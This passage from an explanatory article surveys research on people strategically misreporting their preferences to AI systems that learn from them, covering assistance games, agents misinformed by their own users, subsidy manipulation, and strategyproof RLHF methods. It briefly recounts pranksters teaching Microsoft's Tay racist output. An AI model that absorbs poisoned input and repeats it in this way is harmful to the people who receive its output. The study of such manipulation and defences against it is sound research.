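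Such manipulation can be feasible to calculate even in larger problems. A follow-up paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that a person who knows what the others will demonstrate can find the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem.

### Misinforming one's own agent

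Giving each person a separate agent doesn't remove the incentive. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who tell a learning agent what they want and let it play a repeated game for them. Each agent learns to do well by its user's stated preferences.

In one of their games, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each unit costs either firm 1/2. The table shows what happens when the firms declare different costs to their own agents.

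| Declared costs | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's true profit | Firm 2's true profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both declare 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Firm 1 declares 3/8, firm 2 declares 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Both declare 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

Firm 1 declares a cost below its true one, which makes its agent produce more than the true cost would justify. Firm 2's agent learns to produce less in response, and firm 1 gains more from this than it loses by overproducing. Once both firms misinform their agents, neither can gain by changing its declaration alone, but both earn less than if they had been honest. An Observer who inferred the firms' costs from their agents' output would get 2/5 instead of the true cost of 1/2, even with a perfect model of how the agents play.

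In another game, Kolumbus and Nisan find that misinformation leads to an outcome that both users prefer to the honest one. They also report that users of such agents prefer to be honest in first-price auctions but gain by misinforming their agents in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves are usually advised to do the opposite.

### When misleading behavior costs too much

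People are most tempted to exaggerate when doing so has no consequences for them. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from messages on Twitter, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences.

Let w be the weight people give to reward from their own behavior relative to reward from the Observer's. For a single choice with whole-number rewards from 0 to M, a misleading demonstration loses a person at least 1 from their own behavior and gains them at most M from the Observer's, so honesty is always best if w is greater than M. In a longer task, M must be at least the largest total reward the Observer's actions could produce. In the grid experiment, the second person became honest when w exceeded about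 100.

Repeating the demonstration has a similar effect. Suppose a person's favorite option is worth 1 to them and the next best is worth 0.9. According to a theorem in Fickinger and colleagues' first paper, if the person has to choose more than 20 times before the robot acts once, they can't gain by choosing other options more than half the time. The robot can then infer that the option they choose most often is their favorite.

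Even a small loss from misleading an observer can remove an agent's reason to do it. Suppose three people vote between three options, and one of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two vote for the second and third options, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 1/3 to this person on average, while voting for the second option is worth 0.4. But if each person also gets the option they vote for, the dishonest voter gains 0.07 from the group's result and loses 0.1 by not getting their favorite. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that giving people the option they vote for reduces the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to mislead from 1/3 to 1/9.

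When people can adjust their behavior gradually, the discomfort of acting against their preferences may limit exaggeration without preventing it. Suppose Ana and Ben also lose w times the squared distance between their bedroom temperature and their ideal. Each then exaggerates by 1/w degrees. At w = 1, Ana's bedroom is at 19 and Ben's is at 25. The living room is still at 22, so both have uncomfortable bedrooms and gain nothing.

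An agent is also less likely to teach when it would lose a lot by doing so, because a teacher too has to pass up the immediately best action. If the human who makes office supplies cared more than 205 times as much about their own two items as about the robot's, they would make two staples at θ = 0.49, and the robot would again make the wrong thing.

Even an honest demonstration may show only a person's favorite. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person will choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that a robot carry out each option for a person only the first time that person chooses it, which gives people a reason to reveal their whole ranking. The ranking still doesn't show how strong each preference is, so with m options, the best possible total can exceed the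 one their method achieves by a factor of order √(m log m).

Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, examine what people must give up to maintain a false impression. A regulator pays people to travel in less polluting ways and offers more to those who seem to need more persuasion. A keen cyclist might therefore leave the bicycle at home to look like a keen driver. Earlier models assumed that the regulator immediately believes whatever profile a person presents. In this paper's model, the regulator infers the profile from past choices, so the cyclist has to keep making choices they don't like.

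Araldo and colleagues prove that the cyclist's gain on day t is at most

R × √((t − 1)D/2),

where R is how much more the largest subsidy is worth to the cyclist than the smallest while they imitate a driver. D is the most that one day's choice can distinguish the two profiles, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Manipulation doesn't pay on any day when this limit is below the cost.

Suppose the cyclist normally cycles on 70% of days and prefers cycling to driving by 2 points. The subsidy is between 0 and 1 point per trip and, for simplicity, doesn't change how often anyone cycles. A cyclist who imitates someone who cycles on 60% of days loses at least 0.2 points a day, and the theorem rules out a net gain for the first 11 days. After that, the limit is too loose to rule one out.

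They emphasize that the limit on the gain is lower when the regulator finds profiles harder to tell apart. But a regulator can't tailor subsidies to people it can't tell apart, and similar profiles are also easier to imitate. If our cyclist imitates someone who cycles on 65% of days, the minimum cost falls to 0.1, and the theorem rules out a profit for only 9 days.

In simulations based on travel data from London, people who pretended to have a different preference profile lost more than they gained, except when the regulator believed them at once. This supports making people demonstrate their preferences over time, but the simulation is hard to check because the paper describes its first profile as the keenest on cycling, while its printed parameters make that profile the least keen. Araldo and colleagues also assume that anyone who pretends will imitate the same profile throughout, on the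 grounds that people rarely plan in more complicated ways. Someone who pretended only until the regulator was convinced might do better.

### Correcting for exaggeration

An Observer that understands the incentive can sometimes work backwards from the exaggeration, as with bids in an auction. If it knows that Ana and Ben exaggerate in the way described above, it can calculate each person's ideal as

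(2w × bedroom temperature + living room temperature)/(2w + 1).

With w = 1, bedrooms at 19 and 25, and a living room at 22, this gives the true ideals of 20 and 24. Their average is still 22, so the correction doesn't change the living room, but it would help the Observer choose a hotel room for Ana.

The Observer has to know how much they care about their bedrooms and whether they are exaggerating. If w is really 0.5, their bedrooms will be at 18 and 26, and an Observer that assumes w = 1 will infer ideals of 19.3 and 24.7. If both are honest, correcting for exaggeration with w = 1 makes their ideals look closer together than they are, at 20.7 and 23.3. If they don't care about their bedrooms at all, the Observer can't correct for exaggeration, because many different ideals lead to the same behavior.

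The Observer might instead demand stronger evidence, but this can backfire. In *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024) consider unqualified college applicants who can either study or hire someone to take the exam for them. Suppose studying makes an applicant qualified with probability q and the college catches a cheat with probability ε. If q + ε is at least 1, applicants become steadily more likely to cheat as the college raises the required score, because studying's advantage over cheating shrinks.

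A college that anticipates this can choose its required score accordingly. Xie and colleagues show that it can further discourage cheating by giving extra weight to some effects of applicants' behavior, such as the benefit of successful study. To do this, the college needs to know how often it catches cheats, how often studying works, and how the burdens of studying and cheating vary among applicants. It also sacrifices some of the expected benefit of its admissions, which it originally chose the score to maximize.

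### Limiting the influence of one person

An Observer can also make exaggeration useless by picking Ana or Ben at random and setting the living room to that person's bedroom temperature. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a rule that nobody can manipulate. But Ana and Ben would lose the compromise. Each would have a squared loss of 0 half the time and 16 half the time, or 8 on average, compared with 4 at 22 degrees.

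With three people, the Observer can use the median. Suppose Cleo moves in and her ideal is 21. The median of 20, 21 and 24 is 21, and it stays there if Ana turns her bedroom down to 16 or Ben turns his up to 32. It also stays there if Ben has a medical condition and really needs 30, even though choosing the average, 23.7, would then give a total squared loss of 61, compared with 82 at the median.

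In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this trade-off for AI systems that learn a reward from people's comparisons of possible outputs. They show that with one existing method, a single strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, one person who disagrees with everyone else gains a large influence over the outcome by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

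Any method under which nobody ever gains by misreporting provably achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total for k people, or a tenth for ten people. This is because either one person decides or the method considers only two outcomes, which is also the reason for the result about demonstrations that people care little about.

They therefore propose a method that permits a small gain from misreporting. For each feature, it takes the median of the weights it infers for different people. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable medians consistent with the data. The most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person makes. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also allows a limited gain from misreporting, because ruling it out entirely is usually too restrictive.

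The guarantee holds only if the system can adjust each feature independently, which rules out many real trade-offs. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that their method approaches the best possible total as the number of people and comparisons grows, but the proof relies on the median approaching the average. If two thirds of people want a room at 20 degrees and one third want it at 30, the median stays at 20 and the average at 23.3, however many people there are.
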